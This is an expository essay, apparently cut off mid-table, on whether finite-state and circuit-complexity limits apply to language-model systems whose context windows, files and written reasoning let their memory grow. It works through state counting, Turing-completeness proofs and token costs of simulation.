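# Finite-State Limits on AI Systems with Growing Memory

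## Finite-state limits and the systems they describe

A finite-state limit is a proof that no machine with a fixed number of internal states can do a given task on inputs of every length. The theory is much older than language models, but it applies to them because they read only a bounded stretch of text at a time, which can take only finitely many forms. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (January 2023) stated that a model limited to a bounded string, such as 4,096 tokens, is formally equivalent to a finite automaton, the simplest machine in the theory of computation, and therefore cannot perform some computations.

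Context windows are now far longer than that, and the software around a model can write files, run programs and call other models. Whether the claim still holds for such a system depends on which parts of the system the proof covers.

### Models, windows and harnesses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with tens of thousands of entries. In a forward pass, the network runs once over a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for each token that might come next. A decoding rule picks one, the software adds it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read in one pass. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, write the model as a function T: Σ^N → Δ(Σ) that stays the same from one pass to the next, where Σ is the vocabulary, N is the length of the window and Δ(Σ)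 is the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary.

Many models write intermediate text, called the chain of thought, and read it back before they answer. This text takes up room in the context window like any other text. The harness is the software around the model that builds its inputs, runs its tools and stores its outputs. Its context manager selects which tokens the model sees at each step, which is unavoidable once the text outgrows the window.

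Most language models are transformers, networks in which each pass can access every token in the window. A state-space model instead reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running memory of fixed size, without access to the earlier text itself. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) defines the general class by a finite set S of states, an update rule that maps the current state and the next token to a new state, and an output rule that maps a state to a token. The memory of such a model is log₂|S| bits. The paper also distinguishes parameters from activations, which are often both called "memory". Training fixes the parameters, which are the same for every input, so only the activations can hold information about a particular input. A model with a trillion parameters and a thousand-bit running memory can store a great deal of information about the world in its parameters,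 but it can retain at most a thousand bits about the document it has just read.

The state of a system is everything the system carries from one step to the next that can affect what it does later. The bounded-state assumption is that this state has a fixed, finite number of possible values, however long the input or the run.

### Automata, Turing machines, space and time

A finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, including a starting state, a table that gives the next state for every pair of state and input symbol, and a list of accepting states. It reads its input once from left to right and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. A regular language is the set of all strings that some finite automaton accepts. For example, the strings with an even number of *a*'s form a regular language, which an automaton can recognize with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

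A state-space model, as Jelassi and colleagues define it, is a finite automaton with an output attached. A transformer is also a finite automaton if it picks its next token by a deterministic rule and its harness drops the oldest token whenever a new one arrives and keeps nothing else. The current contents of the window and the incoming token then determine the next contents, so each possible window can serve as one state, and the number of possible windows is astronomically large but finite. Choosing tokens at random does not remove this limit, at least under the usual convention for nondeterministic machines, where a string counts as accepted if some sequence of choices accepts it. Cui and colleagues point out that nondeterministic machines with constant storage also recognize only regular languages.

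A Turing machine has a finite controller like the automaton's, plus an endless tape. At each step, its head reads one cell of the tape, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. The machine is more powerful than the automaton only because its storage can grow. By the Church–Turing thesis, it can carry out any computation, and a system that can match it is Turing-complete. Fifteen states and two tape symbols are enough for a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. Schuurmans obtained this fifteen-state machine by attaching an external memory to a language model.

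Theorists measure a computation's time, the number of steps, and its space, the amount of working storage, as functions of the input length n. Machines whose space stays constant as n grows recognize exactly the regular languages, even if they can move back and forth over the input. Machines whose space grows even slowly can do more. For example, a Turing machine that can revisit its input can check whether two strings of length n are equal using only about log n bits, enough to remember a position. The check is slow, because the head has to travel between the strings again for every symbol. A machine that reads its input only once needs much more space for the same check.

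### Why a small memory cannot compare two long strings

A machine reads a string x of n bits, then a separator, then a second string y of n bits, and must answer "yes" if x = y and "no" otherwise. It makes one pass and keeps B bits of state from each symbol to the next. If n is greater than B, the machine gives a wrong answer on some input.

There are 2^n possible first strings, but the machine can be in at most 2^B states when it reaches the separator. Since 2^n is larger than 2^B, two different first strings, u and v, must leave it in the same state. Now let the second string be u, so that the whole input is either u#u or v#u. In both cases the machine reads the same symbols from the same state after the separator, so it gives the same answer. The right answer is "yes" for u#u and "no" for v#u, so the machine gets one of them wrong.

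With B = 3 and n = 4, for instance, sixteen strings must share eight states, so at least two strings lead to the same state. No fixed B is enough for every n, so the set of strings x#x is not a regular language. Cui and colleagues list it with two other non-regular languages, palindromes and correct binary additions. The bound is also close to the best possible, because a machine can compare x and y by storing x and a counter for its place in y.

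The argument holds however the machine gets from one state to the next, so the machine may do any amount of computing per symbol, with any number of parameters. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, reach the same kind of bound by treating the state as a message. Alice runs the network over the first string and sends the resulting state to Bob, who continues with the second string and announces whether the two are equal. If Bob is always right, the state was a long enough message for an exact equality test, which is known to need a message that grows in proportion to n.

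A system can avoid the limit in two ways without contradicting the proof. The first is to have both strings in its window at once. Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that compares two strings in this setting. The first layer compares each position in the second string with its counterpart in the first, and the second layer checks for any mismatch. The network's width and numerical precision grow only with the logarithm of the strings' length. The limit therefore applies to text that has left the window and gives no reason to expect failure on text that is still there.

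The other way around the limit is to tolerate a small chance of error. Suppose x and y are million-bit strings, read as numbers. The machine picks a random prime below 2^31, stores the remainder when x is divided by it, and compares that with the remainder for y. Equal strings always pass, and unequal strings pass only if the prime divides their difference. A nonzero difference of that size has fewer than a million distinct prime factors, while there are about 105 million primes below 2^31, so the chance of error is under 1%. The machine has stored only about a hundred bits. For any given prime, some unequal strings must still share a remainder, and an opponent who knows the prime can construct such a pair. The exact limit may therefore matter against an opponent, but it probably doesn't for ordinary clerical work.

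### Two meanings of "cannot"

"This system cannot compare two strings" may mean that it fails on strings of some length. The proof establishes this for every machine with a fixed number of bits. That includes a laptop, whose disk and memory are finite, but we don't conclude from this that laptops cannot compare files.

Or it may mean that the system fails on inputs of the length people will give it. The same proof supports this claim only once the state size and input length are specified. Bhattamishra and colleagues do this for a small recurrent network with 128 units of 64 bits each. Its state holds 8,192 bits, so their bounds begin to apply only at lengths above about 8,000. Jelassi and colleagues consider a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token carries a little under 16 bits, so this state has room for at least 2,000 tokens. A user who never enters more than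 a page of text would not reach either limit.

A system can fail at a task even when the task is within its finite-state limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained several networks to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings grew longer than those in training for both Mamba, a state-space model, and an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that also reads one token at a time. The transformers declined much more gradually. In a second test, on passages of ordinary web text, the smallest pretrained transformer, with 410 million parameters, copied far better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, although the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to hold the passage in principle. These models are small, the pretrained ones date from 2023, and the scores are out of date. But the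 experiments show that a trained network may not use all the capacity of its memory, and counting the bits in its state measures only that capacity.

So a finite-state limit runs in one direction. Above the threshold it rules out a perfect record, and below the threshold it is silent.

### The precedent of recurrent networks

Researchers have had a similar dispute before about recurrent neural networks, such as the LSTM, which read an input one item at a time and update a vector of numbers with each one. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that such networks can simulate every Turing machine, and that 1,058 simple units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine.

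The construction treats the tape as two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for those to the right. Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack as a single fraction between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. If q is the current value, pushing a 0 gives q/4 + 1/4 and pushing a 1 gives q/4 + 3/4. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and pushing another 0 turns it into 29/64. Every push makes the fraction two binary digits longer, so the amount of information inside each unit grows without limit while the number of units stays fixed. Siegelmann and Sontag note in the same paper that if the units can only be on or off, the network can simulate nothing more powerful than a finite automaton.

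Real networks use numbers of fixed precision. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, observe that an ordinary 32-bit number can hold roughly 15 such pushes. They also object to the assumption that a network can keep computing without a time limit after it has read the input, since networks in use take one step per symbol. Without unbounded precision and this extra computing time, the simple recurrent network and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, are finite-state. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks at finite precision recognize exactly the regular languages.

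The LSTM is harder to classify because, as Weiss and colleagues show, it can use parts of its memory as counters. They treat these counters as unbounded, but in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to a counter stops having any effect at 2^24, or 16,777,216, so the LSTM is finite-state too by the first meaning of "cannot". That limit hardly matters by the second meaning, and the trained network failed long before reaching it. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize strings of n *a*'s followed by n *b*'s, with n up to 100. It generalized well up to n = 256, then began to accept one *b* too many because its counter's upward and downward steps were not quite the same size. A GRU with the same training already accepted an extra *b* at n = 39.

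Even perfect counters would not let such a machine compare strings. A machine with k counters and a finite set Q of states can reach at most |Q|·(2n + 1)^k configurations after n symbols. This bound is polynomial in n, so 2^n eventually exceeds it. Weiss and colleagues use this to show that such machines cannot recognize palindromes, because two different first halves must lead to the same configuration, as in the proof above.

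Adding a memory does not help either, unless the memory can grow. The neural Turing machine, a 2014 design, gave a network a separate memory that it could read from and write to. *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) points out that a neural Turing machine with finite precision is no more powerful than a finite automaton, because its memory does not grow with the input.

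Cui and colleagues find that many published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete let the window or the precision grow with the input. Such a proof applies to a scaling family, a series of models in which longer inputs get larger models. However, people deploy a fixed system, which uses the same model, window size, precision and context manager for inputs of every length. Cui and colleagues compare the scaling family to Boolean circuits, where each input length has its own circuit and no single circuit is universal.

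### How to check a claim of this kind

A reader can take six steps to test a claim that a system cannot do a task because its state is bounded.

1. Count the state. Include the window, any running memory, and whatever the harness stores between steps, and leave out the parameters.
2. Find out whether any of it can grow during the run, through a longer window, written reasoning, files, tools or further copies of the model. If it can, the bounded-state assumption fails, and the theorem about finite automata no longer covers the whole system. Check too that the claim, or the rebuttal of it, is about a fixed system and has not slipped over to a scaling family.
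3. Work out what the task needs. How many bits must the system hold at the worst moment, given the order in which the input arrives and whether the system can go back to it? How much must it compute without writing anything down? Does the task call for an answer that is always right, or would the random prime do?
4. Turn the limit into a length, and set it beside the lengths that the system will meet.
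5. Measure how much of its memory the system can put to use, because a trained model may fail far below its capacity.
6. If the memory can grow, repeat the tests of ability and safety with the memory filled, and check any means of control that relied on the system forgetting.

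## Counting what a deployed system can store

Before counting the state of a deployed system, one has to decide where the system ends. A coding agent, for example, is a language model whose harness lets it edit files, run programs and search the web. The model alone can carry forward at most one window of text, while the model with a project folder can carry forward hundreds of times as much. A proof that the model alone cannot do a task therefore does not apply to the model with a project folder, even though people call both "the agent".

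### Drawing the boundary

A store belongs to the state only if events in the run can change it and it can affect later steps. The weights (parameters) are therefore not part of the state in an ordinary run, since nothing in the run changes them. An audit log that the agent can never open is also excluded, because it cannot affect later steps.

One way to find all the stores is to follow each output and check whether it can come back as input. A file the agent writes comes back when the agent opens it. A comment the agent posts on a public website may come back later through a web search, so the website can serve as memory even though nobody set it up to do so. If part of such a loop lies outside the system boundary, a finite-state proof covers only the part inside.

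The context window is the obvious store. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* (as of October 2026), instructions, tool definitions, messages, tool results, images and the model's own reasoning all take up room in it. Fixed text takes up room without adding to the state, so a million-token window with 50,000 tokens of fixed instructions has 950,000 tokens that can vary. What stays in the window also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both have 200,000-token windows, but by default Anthropic's interface keeps Opus's earlier reasoning on later turns and removes Haiku's.

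While a transformer generates text, the software caches activations for earlier tokens so that the network need not compute them again. With 1,000 sixteen-bit numbers per token in each of 50 layers, the cache for a million tokens would take up 100 GB. But if the software could rebuild the cache from the tokens in the window, each possible window has exactly one possible cache, so the cache adds nothing to the count. It does add to the count if the software drops a token but keeps later activations that depend on it.

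Tools add storage that the harness may lack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for a model released in September 2026, lists file search, a code interpreter, a hosted command line and control of a computer's screen among the supported tools. A command line comes with a disk and running programs, and an agent that controls a screen can write wherever a person at that screen could. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI began letting users connect several of their own computers to one "dot", an always-on assistant in ChatGPT. Whatever parts of those computers' disks the dot can write to are then part of the system's state.

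A sub-agent that keeps its own context window between requests adds that window to the system's total storage, while one that disappears when it finishes leaves only the message it sent. The weights also count if someone keeps training the model on its own logs. OpenAI does not offer outside developers further training of GPT-6 Astra, so the weights in those developers' systems stay constant.

### A model, a decoding rule and a context manager

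Cui and colleagues describe a fixed system as a triple (T, D, C). T is the trained model with its window of N tokens, D is the decoding rule, and C is the context manager, which keeps a string r of any length and shows the model a part of it. The string starts out as the input, and each step t then has three parts:

- C selects a window from the string: wₜ = C_w(rₜ).
- The model and the decoding rule produce a token: yₜ₊₁ = D(T(wₜ)).
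- C updates the string: rₜ₊₁ = C_r(yₜ₊₁, rₜ).

Suppose the window holds four tokens, the string is *a b c d*, and the model produces *e*. A context manager with a rolling window drops the oldest token and keeps *b c d e*. One that uses compaction has the model summarize the full window, replaces the text with that shorter summary, and continues from there.

T and D carry nothing from one step to the next, so the whole state is in the string r and anything else C stores. T alone has no behavior on inputs longer than N, so any claim about longer inputs is partly a claim about C. Anthropic's interface, for example, returns an error if the input exceeds the window and stops generating when the window is full.

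The definition allows C to be almost anything. Cui and colleagues point out that if C can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete no matter what T is. In their proofs, they restrict C to a window's worth of memory cells, a constant number of extra cells, and token strings in simple structures such as queues. Even then, what the system can compute depends on the choice of C, ranging from constant space with compaction to unlimited space with other designs.

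### One system for every length, or one for each length

A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every function a program can compute, a single member of the class computes it on inputs of every length. A proof about a scaling family shows only that, for each input length, some model in the family works. Cui and colleagues object that such a proof gives a resource bound, meaning how much window or precision is enough for inputs of a given size, but does not establish Turing-completeness.

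The comparison with Boolean circuits draws on a theorem that Savage proved in 1972. If a program answers a yes-or-no question in t(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for each n, some Boolean circuit with on the order of t(n)² gates gives the same answers.

Cui and colleagues sort fourteen works by their assumptions. All fourteen assume that the context window grows, and only two assume constant precision. Here n is the length of the input and t is the number of tokens generated so far.

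- Six works assume a window of n + t tokens and unlimited precision: Dehghani and colleagues (2019), Pérez and colleagues (2019), Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020), Roberts (2024), Nowak and colleagues (2024), and Jiang and colleagues (2026).
- Four assume a window of n + t tokens and a precision that grows more slowly: Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), Qiu and colleagues (2025), and Hou and colleagues (2025).
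- Malach (2024) assumes a window of n + t tokens and constant precision.
- Two works on networks that process the same text repeatedly assume a window of n tokens. Back De Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) use unlimited precision, and Giannou and colleagues (2023) use a precision that grows with the logarithm of n.
- Li and Wang (2025) assume constant precision and a window as large as the working storage that the computation needs.

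Malach and Li, Liu and colleagues claim that a transformer can reproduce a given machine's run on a given input, not that it is Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues accept this kind of result.

Such results are still useful for the text lengths that real systems handle. For example, if the required precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, a million tokens require about 20 bits times some constant, which an existing model might already have. If it does, the proof shows that suitable weights exist for that length, but not that training will find them.

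A defender of the older claims could reply that every computer is finite and that people call programming languages Turing-complete anyway. The fixed system of Cui and colleagues relies on a similar idealization, because it lets the string r grow forever, although any disk is finite. In practice, though, an operator can add a disk without changing the model, whereas a longer window or finer precision gives a different function T, which may need new training. The objection to the older claims is therefore much weaker wherever one set of weights works at every window length.

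### The size of the state

By late 2026, the large developers had mostly reached context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists fourteen models with that size, whereas a year earlier its *Understanding the context window* gave 200,000. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Newer models have similar windows. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has 1,000,000 tokens according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released nine days later, has up to a million for input and output combined, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, which cites Google's model card. Google reached this size much earlier with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists 1,048,576 tokens.

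Subquadratic's Savant model may already be an exception. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, reported its release on 2 December. SnipVote's *SubQSavant* (2026) lists the model's context window as 4 million tokens, but this is weak evidence because the source is a news digest with machine-written summaries.

The size of the context window depends on the product as well as the model. According to AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide, the window in Google's Gemini app is 32,000 tokens without a paid plan and a million on the higher plans. A limit measured in one product may therefore not hold in another.

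The number of states a window can be in depends on its length and the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 2^17, or 131,072, tokens, each position holds 17 bits. A window of 1,000,000 tokens holds 17 million bits, about 2 MB, and has 2^17,000,000 possible contents. This number has about 5.1 million digits. Including windows that aren't full raises the count by less than one part in 100,000.

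Adding one token multiplies the number of possible contents by 131,072. Doubling the window's length squares that number, to 2^34,000,000, but only doubles the number of bits. A 1 GB file store adds 8 billion bits, about 470 times what the original window holds. Bits are usually the better unit for comparing stores, because combining stores adds their bits but multiplies their numbers of states.

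| Store | Size | Bits, at most |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Window of 32,000 tokens | 68 KB | 544,000 |
| Window of 200,000 tokens | 425 KB | 3.4 million |
| Window of 1,000,000 tokens | 2.1 MB | 17 million |
| File store | 1 GB | 8 billion |
| Laptop disk | 1 TB | 8 trillion |
| A trillion 16-bit weights, if training continues | 2 TB | 16 trillion |

A window of ordinary prose holds less information than the ceilings in the table, because prose uses only a tiny share of the possible token sequences. Images can exceed 17 bits per token, because their tokens represent pixels and not entries in the vocabulary. The size of the image files is a safe ceiling on their information, so a hundred images of 200 KB each hold at most 20 MB, roughly ten times the ceiling for a full window of text.

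Compaction does not raise the limit on what a system can store, because a 2,000-token summary holds at most 34,000 bits, however much text it replaces. Anthropic wrote in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that work on long texts no longer needed lossy summarization, but its documentation recommends compaction as the main strategy for long-running conversations. The two statements are compatible if they concern runs of different lengths. A user quoted in the announcement reported that a coding agent can use more than 100,000 tokens searching logs, databases and source code, and ten such rounds would fill even the one-million-token window.

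### The model as a Markov chain

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a model with a rolling window of K tokens as a finite-state Markov chain, a random process in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one. Each text of one to K tokens is a state. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Each state has only two possible successors, one for each token, so at least six-sevenths of the entries in the 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities are zero.

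Once the window is full, it stays full, so the process moves only among texts of exactly K tokens. If every token always has some chance of coming next, the process has a single stationary distribution, so the share of time it spends in each state approaches a value that does not depend on the prompt. After n steps, the gap between the actual probabilities and the stationary ones is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

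Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on a sequence of 40 binary digits, in which each digit depended on the three before it, and computed the network's full transition table. The network settled faster at higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random. It took about 300 steps at the common temperature of 1 and about 30 steps at 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

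The theorem does not imply that a deployed model soon forgets its prompt in this way. With 2^17,000,000 full windows, the least likely has a probability of at most 1 in 2^17,000,000, so ε can be no larger. The bound then halves only after more than 2^17,000,000 tokens. The process may well settle sooner, but the theorem gives no grounds for expecting this within any feasible run.

The paper's results on learning are more relevant to real models. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the transition table for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has about 10^9632 nonzero entries. GPT-3 was trained on 5 × 10^11 tokens of text, so it cannot have learned the table entry by entry. The researchers' bound on the training text needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the vocabulary, whereas counting transitions would need an amount that grows with the number of states. The bound assumes a perfect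 fit to the training data.

They also tested models from 2023 and 2024 on small Markov chains written out in the prompt. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, estimated the transition probabilities better than counting did on a chain with 700 states, and about as well on a chain with 3 states.

### The model as a transducer

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, compare a language model to a finite-state transducer, an automaton that writes an output string. They argue that a trained model with fixed weights is deterministic and of bounded size, so a Turing machine with constant storage, which is equivalent to a transducer, can simulate it. They acknowledge that the transducer would have an astronomical number of states and would offer less insight than the model itself. They describe their paper as "pre-formal", with proofs in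 outline.

In the other direction, they show that for any transducer and any length n, some model simulates it on inputs of up to n symbols. From the two results they conclude that fixed models and transducers have equal power, within the models' input limits. But the second result provides a different model for each length, so by Cui and colleagues' distinction it describes a scaling family.

A further theorem gives a model that has no external memory but simulates any Turing machine using up to k cells of storage. The model has to represent every possible content of those cells, so its size grows at least as fast as 2^k. Storing 100 bits this way takes more than 10^30 entries, while a model that can write to its window needs six tokens for the same 100 bits.

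Wiedermann and van Leeuwen then consider a lineage, an endless series of models in which each one takes over what its predecessor has learned. If an agent keeps its project files when its operator replaces Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, the two models are like consecutive members of a lineage. They prove that lineages are equivalent to interactive Turing machines with advice, which receive an extra string that depends only on the input's length. They call this power "super-Turing" but add that they do not mean lineages can solve undecidable problems. The extra power comes from the advice, which the theorem does not require to be computable. In a real series of models, the people who build each successor play the role of the advice.

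### Common errors in the count

The most common error is probably to leave a store out of the count. The transducer theorem applies to models that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen describe as "devoid of any memory or functional augmentations", so someone who cites it against an agent with a command line has left out the disk. They themselves note that methods for unlimited input need additional space that may grow with the input.

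The opposite error is to count a read-only archive as working memory. Giving an agent access to 10 TB of documents that it cannot change does not add 80 trillion bits to the state, because nothing in the run can alter the archive. Its role is closer to that of the weights. An archive can still reduce how much the agent has to remember, because the agent can consult it again, but the agent cannot store its place or any partial result there. Cui and colleagues make the same distinction when they analyze compaction. The string r may contain a billion tokens of unread input, but they count only what the system has to write down, which stays constant.

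People also mistake "finite" for "small". Wiedermann and van Leeuwen correctly observe that any finite portion of a language can be part of a regular language, which is how a finite-state machine can handle ordinary texts. They also suggest that this explains why language models have trouble with simple arithmetic, logic and planning when the training data contain too few examples. The storage figures don't support that explanation. Adding two twenty-digit numbers takes at most a few hundred bits of storage, and a million-token window has 17 million bits. If a model fails at such a sum, the cause must be its training or how much it can compute before it answers.

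## What a longer context window and written reasoning add

How much a model can compute before it answers depends on how many layers it has and how much text it writes first.

### What one forward pass can compute

In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text collects information from other positions and then updates its own list of numbers. The collecting step, called attention, scores the visible positions for relevance and averages their contributions, weighted by those scores. All positions do this at once, so a network with 60 layers does 60 rounds, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

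This resembles a Boolean circuit of fixed depth, where depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. AC0 is the same class without majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the usual method for such proofs in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, which is to replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Averaging over n positions requires majority gates, but only at constant depth, and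 the number of layers is also constant, so the total depth stays constant.

The complexity class of transformers depends on their numerical precision. At constant precision, they drop to AC0, which provably excludes checking whether a string has an even number of *a*'s, something a two-state automaton can do. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) note in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that some transformers compute this function reliably at all practical lengths, so the exclusion matters little in practice. Raising the precision does not lift the TC0 limit, which Chiang (2024) extends in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* to precision far beyond what anyone could compute with.

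TC0 circuits can multiply numbers, sort lists and compare strings. The tasks that theorists believe lie outside TC0 are those in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times and asks where each cup ended up. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton can easily track them with seven bits of state. Yet this problem is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, state that transformers cannot simulate all finite automata in one pass unless TC0 equals NC1. Nobody has ruled that out. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even whether TC0 equals P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, remains an open question.

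The TC0 result also doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. If a task has only finitely many inputs, some constant-depth circuit can solve it by storing every answer. Many serial tasks also need much less depth than they seem to. To follow the cups, a network can combine the rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand rearrangements. If each round took two layers, a 64-layer network would have enough depth for 2^32 rearrangements. So when a model loses track of the cups after twenty moves, the TC0 limit is probably not the reason.

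Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallel design, which makes training efficient by letting hardware process all positions at once. They expect similar limits in any architecture that can be scaled up this way.

### What written steps add

Each token in a chain of thought adds another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use what earlier passes have written. A model tracking the cups can write down the arrangement after every move, so each pass only has to apply one move to the latest arrangement.

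The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out the main cases, and Kolaitis and Sengupta later refined them. The table assumes precision that grows with log n. Some of the results also assume a simplified form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
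| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

The third row is the first where a transformer matches the finite automaton, and it needs roughly one written step per input symbol to do so. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern one class lower for constant-precision transformers, which stay within AC0 when they write about log n steps. They also showed that longer chains of steps can reproduce a Boolean circuit gate by gate. A program that runs for t steps corresponds to a circuit of about t log t gates.

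To simulate a Turing machine, the model writes one token per machine step, recording the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The text doesn't contain the tape, so the model has to compute which symbol the head is reading. It adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the latest earlier step at that position, and looks up the symbol written there. For example, if the head starts at cell 0, writes a 1 and moves right, then writes a 0 and moves left, the moves add up to zero. The head is then back at cell 0, where it last wrote a 1, so it reads a 1. Each operation is a sum or a lookup over the whole text, which a fixed number of layers can do.

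This method needs the entire history in the context window, so the window must hold n + t tokens for a run of t steps. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) cites a proof that a model that keeps its full history in a window of polynomial length can solve only problems in P.

### The window as a queue

A computation often needs far more time than space. For example, a program can search through billions of positions in a puzzle while storing only the current one. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that if a model can drop text it no longer needs, its context window has to grow only with the space the computation uses.

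WINDOW[s(n)] is the class of yes-or-no problems that a transformer of constant bit-size can solve with a rolling window of about s(n) tokens and a chain of thought of any length. Bit-size is the number of parameters times the bits in each, so keeping it constant means that neither the network nor its precision grows with the input length n. SPACE[s(n)] is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s(n) tape cells. The theorem is that WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)] for every non-decreasing s(n) that is at least n.

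A Turing machine can use about s(n) tape cells to reproduce everything the transformer does. It keeps the last s(n) tokens on its tape, computes the next token with a similar amount of extra space, appends it, deletes the oldest token and erases its scratch work.

The other direction uses the Post machine, a finite controller attached to a queue. At each step, the controller removes the symbol at the front, changes state, and adds a symbol at the back. A rolling window already works like this, with the oldest token at the front. Li and Wang build a transformer that uses attention to look up the oldest token and the rest of the network to apply the controller's table. Each token stands for a tape symbol and a controller state, so the newest token always shows the controller's current state.

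For example, a window of four cells might hold the number 3 in binary, lowest digit first, as 1 1 0 0. To add 1, the machine starts in the state "carry".

1. The oldest digit is 1. The model writes 0 and stays in "carry". The window is now 1 0 0 0.
2. The oldest digit is again 1. The model writes 0 and stays in "carry". The window is 0 0 0 0.
3. The oldest digit is 0. The model writes 1 and switches to "done". The window is 0 0 0 1.
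4. The oldest digit is 0. The model copies it. The window is 0 0 1 0, which is 4.

An extra cell to mark where the number begins would let the machine keep counting. A window of 1,000 cells can then count past 10^300, while a window that never drops anything fills up after one step per free cell. This is why a polynomial window with dropping can solve the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable in polynomial space, which includes Sokoban puzzles. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than P.

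Savings in space can be large even for ordinary programs. Li and Wang cite Williams's 2025 theorem that a computation taking t steps on a Turing machine can be done with only about √(t log t) cells. For 10^12 steps, that is around 6 million cells, up to a constant factor, although the theorem does not guarantee the same running time.

The result still describes a scaling family, but the family is close to a single system. Extending the window changes only the positional encoding, the part of the network that represents distances between tokens, and an explicit formula specifies how to adjust it.

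The theorem also assumes a context manager with a rolling window. If generation stops when the window is full, as in Anthropic's interface, a run can last only as many tokens as fit in the window. The weights in the proof are hand-designed, so training may not find them.

### The price in tokens

A Post machine can reach a cell only when that cell arrives at the front of the queue. Each time the simulated machine moves its head left, the Post machine has to cycle through the whole queue. A computation with s cells and t steps therefore takes on the order of t × s tokens. With 1,000 cells and 1,000,000 steps, that is about 10^9 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a model would take almost four months to write them.

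Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, reduced the number of tokens needed per step by using many queues of different sizes. They represent each tape as two stacks and spread each stack over several levels of queues, where the small queues hold the cells near the head and the large ones hold the rest. With 1,000 cells and three levels, the queues hold around 10, 100 and 1,000 symbols. Moving symbols between the first and second levels takes about 100 tokens but happens only about once every 10 steps. Moving them between the second and third takes about 1,000 tokens but happens only about once every 100 steps. Each kind of move therefore averages around 10 tokens per step.

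In general, each step takes about s^(6k/K) tokens, where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. For two tapes, K = 24 gives the square root of s, or about 32 tokens in the example. Li and Wang put K between 1,000 and 10,000 in current models, which makes the exponent close to zero.

Zhou and Lu go further with looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers L times before writing each token. Their construction divides both the context window and the number of tokens by L. With two levels of queues and 1,000 cells, L can be about 32.

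| Construction | Window, in tokens | Tokens written |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Full history in view | over 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
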